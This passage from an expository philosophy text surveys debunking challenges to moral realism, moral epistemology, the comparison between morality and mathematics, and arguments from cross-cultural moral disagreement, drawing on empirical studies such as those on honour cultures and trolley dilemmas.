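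A defender of Street could say that the sailors don't have to know where Bermuda is to conclude that a drifting boat will probably miss it, because the ocean is large. Similarly, there are countless consistent sets of values, and a process that the truth doesn't influence will probably not arrive at the right one. Vavova replies that this argument doesn't depend on evolution. There are also countless consistent sets of beliefs about the physical world, and only one is right, so the same reasoning would lead people to doubt everything.

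Vavova seems right that the biology adds little to the argument, but this may not be enough to protect realists. People can answer the general doubt about the physical world, at least to their own satisfaction, by explaining how physical things affect their senses. Non-naturalists can't explain moral beliefs this way. Vavova's argument therefore counts more against Street's use of evolution than against Field's challenge, which Field posed without mentioning evolution. She grants that a general demand to explain moral knowledge may be legitimate and important.

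Street's argument also risks undermining itself if it applies to reasons for belief. Natural selection presumably led people to treat the fact that every tiger so far has eaten meat as a reason to think the next one will. If this origin discredits beliefs about reasons, it also discredits the belief that Street's evidence is a reason to doubt realism. She can't use that evidence to convince a realist while denying that the realist can recognise good evidence.

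### Self-evidence, concepts and mutual adjustment

Realists who answer these objections still need to explain how people acquire moral knowledge. Hume observed that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such gaps are common, since no conclusion about psychology follows from premises that don't mention psychology. But people can check psychological claims by observing how others behave, and it is less clear what they could check a basic moral claim against.

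Some realists think that certain moral claims are self-evident, meaning that properly understanding them is enough to justify believing them. Parfit, for example, thought that people could respond to a belief's intrinsic credibility. Self-evidence requires no special faculty, though understanding a claim may take a lot of thought. The belief that agony is bad seems a good candidate. But natural selection might make a false claim seem credible too, so credibility alone isn't enough to answer Street's argument. The candidates also tend to be very general, so a person who is sure that people deserve respect may still not know whether to lie to a dying friend.

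Other realists appeal to competence with moral concepts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau believe it is part of the concept of wrongness that slaughtering people for recreation is wrong. If so, anyone who fully grasps the concept can know this, which would neatly explain why moral beliefs match moral truths. It would also mean that morality could not be about just anything, which would help Vavova and Enoch. But if Evers and Streumer are right, a person who grasps the concept knows only that such slaughter is wrong *if* anything is.

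The most widely accepted method is to adjust judgements and principles to fit each other, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Suppose someone believes that doctors should always save as many lives as possible. She then considers a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth and giving them his organs. If she is confident that this would be wrong, she has to revise the principle, perhaps by adding that doctors may not use people merely as a supply of parts. If the new principle fits and explains her other judgements, the principle and the judgements support each other. She may eventually drop a judgement that fits no principle she can defend.

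Scientists also adjust theories and observations to each other, but a telescope can produce a result that nobody expected or wanted. In ethics, the evidence against a theory is always another moral judgement, so the method would give a consistent Caligula no reason to change his views. It therefore needs starting points that deserve some trust of their own, which self-evidence or conceptual competence might provide.

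Street's comparison to contaminated tools is apt only if none of the judgments people start from deserves any trust. If some do, people can use them to correct the others, as they may have done when they rejected the idea that outsiders matter less.

Some realists think that moral knowledge doesn't need principles. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy believe that a person can be justified in judging an act wrong without being able to give any general ground for it. Wielenberg compares quick moral judgements with a native speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and people's moral judgements may likewise follow principles that they can't discover by reflection. He thinks that such judgements are justified if the process behind them is reliable. This could explain how a child knows that tormenting a cat is wrong,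 but it doesn't answer Field's question, because it doesn't explain why the hidden principles are the true ones.

### How far mathematics is a good model

Plato compared knowledge of mathematics with knowledge of the Good, and many realists still find the comparison helpful. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, quotes James Rachels's objection that morality, unlike mathematics, has no proofs. But every proof starts from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof because they seem evident or because they organise and explain results that mathematicians already believe. People adjust moral judgements and principles to fit each other in much the same way.

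The parallel also holds for questions people can't answer. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Many mathematical realists neither accept nor reject it, because neither answer fits clearly better with the rest of what they believe. A moral realist could likewise suspend judgement about a hard case without doubting that slavery is wrong.

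Harman thought that the comparison between mathematics and morality fails because physicists need mathematics, but never morality, to explain what they observe. Clarke-Doane argues in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* that the usefulness of mathematics in physics may justify people's mathematical beliefs, but that justifying those beliefs is different from explaining why they are reliable. A physicist could have excellent reasons to believe in numbers without knowing how human brains came to be right about them.

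Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that people evolved to believe that 2 + 3 = 5 because it is true, and those who believed that 2 + 3 = 4 would have died out. But suppose someone sees two lions enter a cave, then three more, and goes in after four come out, thinking it is safe. He is killed because another lion is still inside. Pure logic can express this fact without mentioning the number five, by saying that there is a lion, and a different lion, and so on. If facts about lions and logic explain his death, the explanation doesn't need truths about numbers, just as Street's explanation of parental care doesn't need moral truths. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, attributes the impression that it does need them partly to a confusion between arithmetic and logic. He concludes that if such arguments undermine moral beliefs, they undermine mathematical beliefs too.

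Harman's contrast still matters for justification. Field's challenge might tempt someone to give up arithmetic, but she has a strong reason not to, because she would also have to give up most of physics. Science gives moral beliefs no comparable support. Enoch's argument from deliberation is meant to provide a substitute. If it fails, a moral realist has less reason than a mathematician to accept an unexplained match between beliefs and facts.

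Another reply to Field's challenge is much harder to accept in ethics than in mathematics. Some philosophers believe that every consistent mathematical theory is true of its own objects. If they are right, a mathematician who avoids contradiction can hardly go wrong, and Field agrees that this would explain how people get mathematical knowledge. Moral knowledge would be just as easy to explain if every consistent set of norms were true in the same way, but then a slaveholder with consistent norms would have moral knowledge too.

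## The argument from the variety of moral opinion

A realist who denies that every consistent set of norms is true has to say that many of the moral codes people have lived by are wrong about something. Slaveholders were mistaken, and so were people who left unwanted infants to die or killed to avenge an insult. Philosophers have long been suspicious of this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who noticed that people disagree about whether the same thing is good or bad, and concluded that "there is nothing by nature good or bad". Sextus also denied that anyone has moral knowledge. According to the encyclopedia's *Moral Relativism*, Greek philosophers who rejected objectivity were more often sceptics like him than relativists, who hold that each society has its own moral truths. Modern philosophers have used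 moral disagreement to argue both that there are no objective values and that nobody would know about them if they existed.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

Mackie called his other main argument against objective values the argument from relativity. It goes roughly like this:

1. Moral codes vary a great deal between societies and periods, and between groups within a society.
2. If these codes express perceptions of objective values, most of the perceptions must be badly distorted.
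3. It is easier to explain the variation by supposing that moral codes reflect people's ways of life.
4. So there are probably no objective values.

Mackie thinks, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than living that way because they first saw that it was right. He says a code may idealise a way of life, so that people approve of a stricter monogamy than they practise. This is his answer to the objection that standards can't simply be copies of how people live, since people often fall short of them. Moral reformers seem harder for him to explain, since they reject part of the code they grew up with. He thinks they are usually extending rules they already accept, for the sake of consistency. An abolitionist, for instance, might apply to slaves a rule about fair treatment that his society already applied to free men.

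Mackie did not think that disagreement proves anything by itself. Astronomers once disagreed about whether the earth moves, even though there was a fact of the matter. He thought that scientists disagree because they draw speculative conclusions from too little evidence, and that this does not plausibly explain why people disagree about monogamy. Disagreement may even seem to favour realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral realism notes that two people who disagree, rather than merely differ, seem to be making contradictory claims. Non-cognitivists reply that people can also disagree by having attitudes that clash, as when one person wants a window open and another wants it shut.

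Philosophers usually interpret Mackie's argument as an inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this interpretation, because his explanation, that moral codes reflect how people live, could be true whether or not there are objective values. People might approve of monogamy because of how they live, and monogamy might still be objectively right. If Mackie's explanation is correct, it shows only that we don't need moral facts to explain why moral codes differ.

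Realists such as Michael Smith point out that people have come to agree about some moral questions, including slavery, and take this as a sign that people are discovering moral facts. If changes in how people live explain the agreement as well as the disagreement, the agreement is no longer evidence for realism. Realists would also find it harder to answer Harman's objection that nobody needs moral facts to explain anything.

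Mackie's defenders need a further premise about what realism predicts before they can use disagreement as evidence against it. David Wiggins suggested in 1987 that if something is true, people will come to agree about it under favourable circumstances. If this premise holds for moral truths, moral disagreement should fade among people who are informed, careful and unbiased. Realists could reject the premise and say that moral facts may be beyond anyone's reach, but few want to. Shafer-Landau has said that this position has "about zero appeal".

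The argument therefore depends on how much moral codes differ and whether the differences would survive in good conditions. Researchers know much more about the first question than the second.

### What moral codes have in common

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry believes that morality is a collection of rules for cooperation. He predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, sharing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) describes how Curry and colleagues tested this in 2019 on anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. Trained coders read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 cases in which people judged one of the seven kinds of behaviour good or bad. People judged the behaviour good in all but one case, in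 which they admired open theft as a display of dominance.

Alfano and colleagues then used a computer to search for the same values in about 1.6 million words on 256 societies. They compiled lists of words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "fealty" for deference, and measured how often the words occurred. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

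| Value | Human coders, 60 societies | Computer, 256 societies |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 80 |
| Group loyalty | 73 | 90 |
| Returning favours | 72 | 74 |
| Bravery (for the computer, also generosity) | 53 | 81 |
| Deference | 58 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 78 |

The computer's figures are too high. In the paragraphs humans had already coded, 138 were about family values, but the computer flagged 579, 469 of them wrongly. It also couldn't distinguish a passage that praised helping one's family from one that condemned it. Alfano and colleagues argue that the computer probably makes similar errors for all the societies, so the values are about as common in the societies nobody coded by hand as in those that humans coded. This seems reasonable, but the human coding remains the better evidence.

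Even the human coding supports only limited conclusions. Coders found fairness in only 15% of societies, probably because anthropologists seldom wrote about it rather than because most societies lack it. They found almost no condemnation of the seven kinds of behaviour, but this doesn't show that every society approves of all of them. Because the coders looked only for these seven, they could not have found out how much societies differ about sex, food or the gods.

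People who share these values may also rank them differently. Alfano and colleagues quote a description of blood feuds in Montenegro. Members of the tribe who were not involved in a feud badly wanted it to end, but they also respected a clan that kept trying to even the score. They valued both peace and revenge, and another society with the same two values might have put peace first.

Societies may differ most in whom their moral rules protect. The Bedouin had a rule against robbery, but according to one observer, stealing an enemy's cattle was "an exploit to be proud of". Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people condemned wrongs less severely when they had happened long ago or far away, or when an authority approved of them. A slaveholder could accept all seven of Curry's rules. He might love his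 family, repay his debts and respect his neighbours' property, in which he would include their slaves. He would disagree with an abolitionist about whom the rules protect, and finding the seven rules in every society would not settle that disagreement.

### How much they differ

People brought up in Europe or North America are likely to think that hurting someone on purpose is much worse than doing so by accident. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people everywhere agree. They told short stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional. In one story, a man took someone else's bag, either deliberately or because he mistook it for his own. Others were about hitting a person, poisoning a village well and breaking a food taboo. Participants rated on five-point scales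 how bad the act was, how much the man deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

Overall, the odds of a judgement one point more severe were five times as high when the man acted intentionally or had a motive. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. Among the Himba of Namibia and on the Fijian island of Yasawa, it was not statistically significant overall. In some Pacific societies, people consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking, which may have affected the answers on Yasawa.

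The participants agreed more about excuses. In all ten societies, they judged a man much less harshly for hitting someone if he did it in self-defence or to get at a bucket he needed to put out a fire. They did not excuse a man in any of the societies for sincerely believing that it was good to hit weak people to toughen them up. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a weak form of belief in moral objectivity may be nearly universal.

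Their results may exaggerate how deep the differences go. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some acts only by what happened. In Los Angeles, a driver who didn't know he was speeding still gets a fine. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, studied attitudes to incest in Madagascar, where people expect catastrophe to follow even if the couple didn't know they were related. Astuti and Bloch found that people understood that such a couple was not to blame, so this expectation did not show indifference to intention. People were also thinking about what incest does to a society. A participant on Yasawa who rates an accidental theft as very bad may likewise be answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind.

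Dilemmas about killing show a similar mixture. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website, with at least 200 from each country. Each dilemma involved a runaway trolley about to kill five people. On average, 81% of participants in a country would divert it onto a side track where it would kill one person. When the side track looped back and the trolley would stop only by hitting that person, 72% would divert it. Only 51% would push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Support for the three actions followed the same order in all 42 countries.

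The website's visitors were not typical of their countries, and about a third were young, college-educated men. However, *Small-scale utilitarianism* also reports that a high proportion of people in a farming population in Nicaragua were willing to sacrifice one person for several. The shared order suggests that people everywhere respond to some of the same features of the cases, but they still disagree about what to do. On average, people in the same country were almost evenly divided about the footbridge.

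Awad and colleagues also found that willingness to sacrifice one person was more common in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. The correlation across countries was 0.67 for the case with the simple side track. They suggest that people who would sacrifice someone seem less trustworthy, and that looking untrustworthy is riskier where friends are hard to replace. This explanation is close to Mackie's claim that moral opinions reflect ways of life. But the finding is only a correlation, and it depended mostly on the Asian countries in the sample.

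Countries moved further apart on 27 of 40 values in the World Values Survey, which covered 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The spread of national averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis considered obedience an important quality in children. In the most recent, the figures were 18% and 49%. Most of the divergence happened in the earlier decades, and countries in the same region have become more alike.

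Some norms have shifted in a similar direction across societies. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) covers 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated how appropriate it is to do things like sing on a bus or argue in a library. In the 26 societies with figures from twenty years earlier, people had generally become more permissive, though stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. The behaviours rated are mostly matters of manners, so these changes matter less to Mackie's argument than changing views about divorce or euthanasia.

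National averages cannot show what people would think if they had considered the matter carefully, which is the more important question for realists.

### Killing for honour

The best way to test the realists' explanations of disagreement is to apply them all to one case. Alfano and colleagues quote an anthropologist's account of the Pashtun of Swat, in what is now northern Pakistan, in the mid-twentieth century. The Pashtun there considered revenge murder the appropriate response to any serious insult, and an unavenged murder dishonoured the dead man's family. Suppose a man there kills someone who has gravely insulted him, and a foreign critic thinks this is wrong.

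Realists often say that moral disagreements rest on disagreements about ordinary facts. People who disagree about the death penalty, for example, may disagree only about whether it deters murderers. The avenger and his critic may disagree about what happens to a family that lets an insult pass. But they could settle this and still disagree about whether honour is worth a life. Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that did not rest on the facts when he studied the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s and 1950s. He found that they were less troubled than white Americans by some ways of making animals suffer, although they did not think animals felt less pain. Brandt concluded that the two groups differed in their basic moral attitudes, but Michele Moody-Adams has criticised his interpretation.

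Another reply is that people apply the same principles in different conditions. The avenger and the critic might both accept that people may do what is necessary to protect their families. Where there are no police or courts to rely on, a reputation for revenge may be the only protection a family has. Revenge killing could then be permissible in Swat and wrong in Stockholm under the same principle. A realist can easily accept this, since the principle could still be stance-independent.

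Mackie thought this reply had limited force. If only the general principles are objective, a rule about killing or marriage is right only because of circumstances, and would be wrong in others. He also thought that people treat much more than general principles as basic. They often judge something right or wrong because it arouses an immediate response in them, and the same thing may arouse a completely different response in someone else. An avenger presumably acts because doing nothing seems shameful to him, not because he has calculated how much safer his family will be.

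A realist could answer that the avenger's motive need not be his justification. If killing protects his family, it might be permissible for that reason even if he thinks only of his honour. This reply is fair when revenge does protect families, but people may go on valuing honour after revenge has stopped being useful.

The social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in 1996 that this had happened in the American South, where white people commit some kinds of violence more often than white Northerners do. Many early settlers in the South came from herding societies, such as parts of Scotland. Herders can lose everything to thieves in one night, so it helps to be known for violent retaliation. Nisbett and Cohen think Southerners inherited a "culture of honor" that permits a harsh response even to a minor insult, long after most of them had stopped keeping cattle.

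In one experiment, researchers wrote to employers across the United States as a job applicant who admitted that he had killed a man in a fight. The victim had been having an affair with his fiancée and had mocked him in a bar. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. When the applicant admitted to car theft instead, there was no such difference, so the Southerners were not simply more forgiving.

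John Doris and Alexandra Plakias think this is a good candidate for a disagreement that would survive ideal conditions. All the employers had read the same account of the fight, so it is hard to attribute the difference to ignorance of the facts. Self-interest, which Thomas Nagel and Shafer-Landau blame for much moral disagreement, doesn't seem to explain it either, since none of the employers had anything to gain from approving of the killing. Self-interest doesn't explain even actual revenge very well, since an avenger risks his own life.

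David Brink offers realists a better reply. He counts a lack of systematic reflection as a shortcoming, like a lack of evidence. A Southern employer may never have tried to reconcile his sympathy for the killer with his other beliefs, such as the belief that a person's life matters more than someone else's pride. Nisbett and Cohen did not ask what such an employer would think if he tried. Doris and Plakias admit that their conclusion is tentative and that such explanations remain open.

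Parfit also hoped that reflection would bring agreement. He pointed out that people have only recently begun to reason about morality without relying on religion, and compared this with science before the scientific revolution. If the comparison holds, it is too early to conclude that people will never agree. But moral philosophers have reflected more than most, and they still disagree about whether only consequences matter. Brian Leiter thinks their disagreement is stronger evidence against realism than differences between cultures are. Realists can reply that philosophers disagree mainly about very general theories. Hardly any utilitarian or Kantian thinks that an insult justifies a killing, so a realist could claim that people can find out the truth about honour killing while leaving open whether they can find out which theory is correct.

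Brink and others suggest that some moral questions have no correct answer because the relevant words are vague or because two values cannot be compared. This might be true of how to weigh honour against politeness, but it is less helpful for the fiercest disagreements. Don Loeb and others object that competent people would presumably notice that a question had no answer and stop arguing about it so confidently.

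It is also hard to say which conditions would be ideal. The critic may think that anger distorts the avenger's judgement, while the avenger may think that someone who feels no anger at an insult has missed something important. If we define good conditions as those in which people judge correctly, the two will agree in them, but only by definition. We could instead define them without mentioning correct judgement, as being well informed, calm and consistent, but then nobody knows whether the two would agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is probably right that confident estimates of how much disagreement would survive are premature, and this applies to both Parfit's hopes and Mackie's doubts.

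### Disagreement and moral knowledge

More recent versions of the argument cast doubt on whether anyone knows the moral facts, rather than on whether such facts exist. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that your belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. Suppose two equally thoughtful people have read the same evidence about capital punishment but disagree about whether it is wrong. If McGrath is right, neither knows whether it is wrong, even if one of them is correct. The argument doesn't require ideal conditions, because two people can be equally well placed to judge without being perfectly placed.

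McGrath applies this argument only to controversial questions such as capital punishment and eating meat. Almost everyone thinks that pain is bad and that parents should care for their children. Error theorists deny even these claims, but McGrath thinks a very unusual opinion is a reason not to regard the person who holds it as equally reliable. Some evidence also suggests that clear majorities of ethicists favour one side in several debates that seem evenly balanced, which would limit her conclusion further.

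McGrath's treatment of unusual opinions has the awkward consequence that, in a society where almost everyone accepted slavery, people had a good reason to ignore the first abolitionists, because their opinion was very unusual. McGrath could reply that most of the abolitionists' opponents were biased and their opinions should not have counted. But then someone has to decide who is biased, and in ethics people tend to decide this partly by looking at others' moral opinions.

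Enoch defends something like this practice, arguing that a disagreement can itself be a reason to trust the other person less. If you have good grounds for thinking that torture is wrong and someone tells you that it is fine, you have a reason to doubt their judgement. This is convincing about torture, but dismissing everyone who disagrees about capital punishment in the same way would be dogmatic. McGrath's principle is also controversial among philosophers who are as competent as she is, so it may imply that she doesn't know it is true.

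Olle Risberg and Folke Tersman (2019) are among the philosophers who have explored a way to extend the argument to less controversial beliefs. They treat disagreement as a symptom of a problem with how people form moral beliefs in general. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. A person knows something only if she could not easily have formed a false belief by the same method.
2. Other people have used her method and reached opposite moral beliefs.
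3. So she could easily have reached those beliefs too.
4. So even if her moral beliefs are true, they are not knowledge.

This bears on Clarke-Doane's claim that moral beliefs may be safe. A Northern employer who condemns the killing in the bar could apparently have thought otherwise if his family had settled a few hundred miles further south.

Whether this means he doesn't know the killing was wrong depends on what counts as the same method. Southerners used the same method if his was to trust the attitudes he grew up with, but perhaps few of them did if his was to consider the matter from the victim's point of view as well as the killer's. Clarke-Doane had a similar problem with the stuck machine. Nobody seems to have a principled way to decide what counts as the same method, so the argument is inconclusive, though it should worry anyone who can't say how their method differs from the method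 of people they disagree with.

According to Björnsson and Francén Olinder, Enoch generally separates the different arguments from disagreement and replies that each one fails or makes realism only slightly less plausible. If disagreement is just a symptom of unreliable methods, it adds little to the challenge of explaining how moral beliefs could match moral facts. Enoch thinks he has met that challenge by appealing to the goodness of survival. But this explanation is least useful where people disagree most. A herder's reputation for revenge may have kept his family alive, so natural selection could explain why he approves of revenge just as well as it explains why his critic condemns it.

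In 1987, William Tolhurst argued from possible rather than actual disagreement. For any moral belief, he said, there could be someone who shares all the believer's non-moral beliefs and reasons just as well, but rejects that moral belief. Caligula might be such a person. Tolhurst thought that two people who are alike in every way that matters to justification can't be justified in believing opposite things, so if realism were true, no moral belief would be justified. He allowed that realists could avoid this conclusion by supposing that some people have a special ability to recognise moral truth, an ability Mackie found incredible. Tolhurst left open whether realists could make sense of it. Realists could also deny his principle about justification, since some philosophers think the same evidence can permit opposite beliefs.

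### Whether the argument proves too much

Philosophers disagree about almost everything, including free will, numbers and moral realism itself. Shafer-Landau objects that if persistent disagreement showed there were no facts about morality, it would also show there were none about the rest of philosophy. But surely there is a fact about whether there are numbers that exist outside space and time.

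The objection is more serious if the argument undermines itself. If disagreement showed that every claim in a disputed subject is false, the claim that there are no objective values would be false too, because metaethics is a disputed subject. The sceptical versions have a milder problem. If disagreement prevents knowledge, it presumably prevents people from knowing the controversial principles about knowledge on which these arguments rely. The principles could still be true, but a sceptic could hardly expect a realist to accept them.

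This objection is weaker against Mackie's argument than against the others, because his doesn't rely on disagreement alone. He says that people's ways of life explain their moral opinions, and nobody thinks that some philosophers believe in numbers because of how they live. A defender of Mackie can therefore admit that philosophers disagree about numbers as much as people disagree about morality, and still draw different conclusions about the two.

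Tersman has also tried combining disagreement with the evolutionary challenge. Disagreement may not refute realism by itself, but it could still count against realism as part of a larger case. This seems the most sensible way to use disagreement, though anyone making that case would also have to answer the replies to the evolutionary challenge.

### Whether people with different codes mean the same thing

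How much disagreement matters also depends on what realists think is part of the world. Disagreement hardly affects Leslie's theory, because an ethical requirement could create a universe whether or not anyone agreed about it. It also poses little threat to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau as long as they rely only on their moral fixed points. Someone who kills for revenge can agree that it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation, since he thinks he has a much better reason to kill. But most realists also hold that there is a fact about whether his reason is good enough.

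Naturalists can explain much moral error. Human needs are complicated and the evidence about them is hard to interpret, so if wrongness consists in thwarting those needs, people may be wrong about it for the same reasons they were long wrong about medicine. Naturalists have more trouble explaining how people who apply "wrong" to such different acts can all be referring to one property, as Moral Twin Earth showed. Jackson's theory is the most vulnerable to this argument, because he concedes that the theory leads to relativism if people's mature opinions don't converge.

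Non-naturalists can't say that wrongness causes people to use the word "wrong" as they do, because they think wrongness has no effects. Enoch builds on a suggestion by Ralph Wedgwood that a normative word refers to whatever property makes its usual role in people's thinking "largely OK". For example, when people judge that they have most reason to do something, they usually then intend to do it. On this view, "most reason" would refer to the property that makes this step a good one.

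Björnsson and Francén Olinder doubt that this is enough. In two communities like those of Earth and Moral Twin Earth, people who judge that they ought to do something then intend to do it, but the two communities reach the judgement in different ways. If the theory also has to make sense of how people reach their judgements, "ought" may refer to different properties in the two communities, and the avenger and his critic might be talking past each other too.

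Realists often say that this can't be right, because people with very different codes so obviously seem to contradict each other. They use the same point against relativists and non-cognitivists. Björnsson and Francén Olinder reply that this argument gets weaker as the differences get deeper. Standard theories of reference would make it far from obvious that the two communities mean the same thing by "ought", even if they do, so these theories can't explain why it seems obvious to us that the communities disagree. Realists would need a special explanation that doesn't apply to other subjects. Non-cognitivists can already explain it by saying that one side wants people to stop killing for honour and the other does not.
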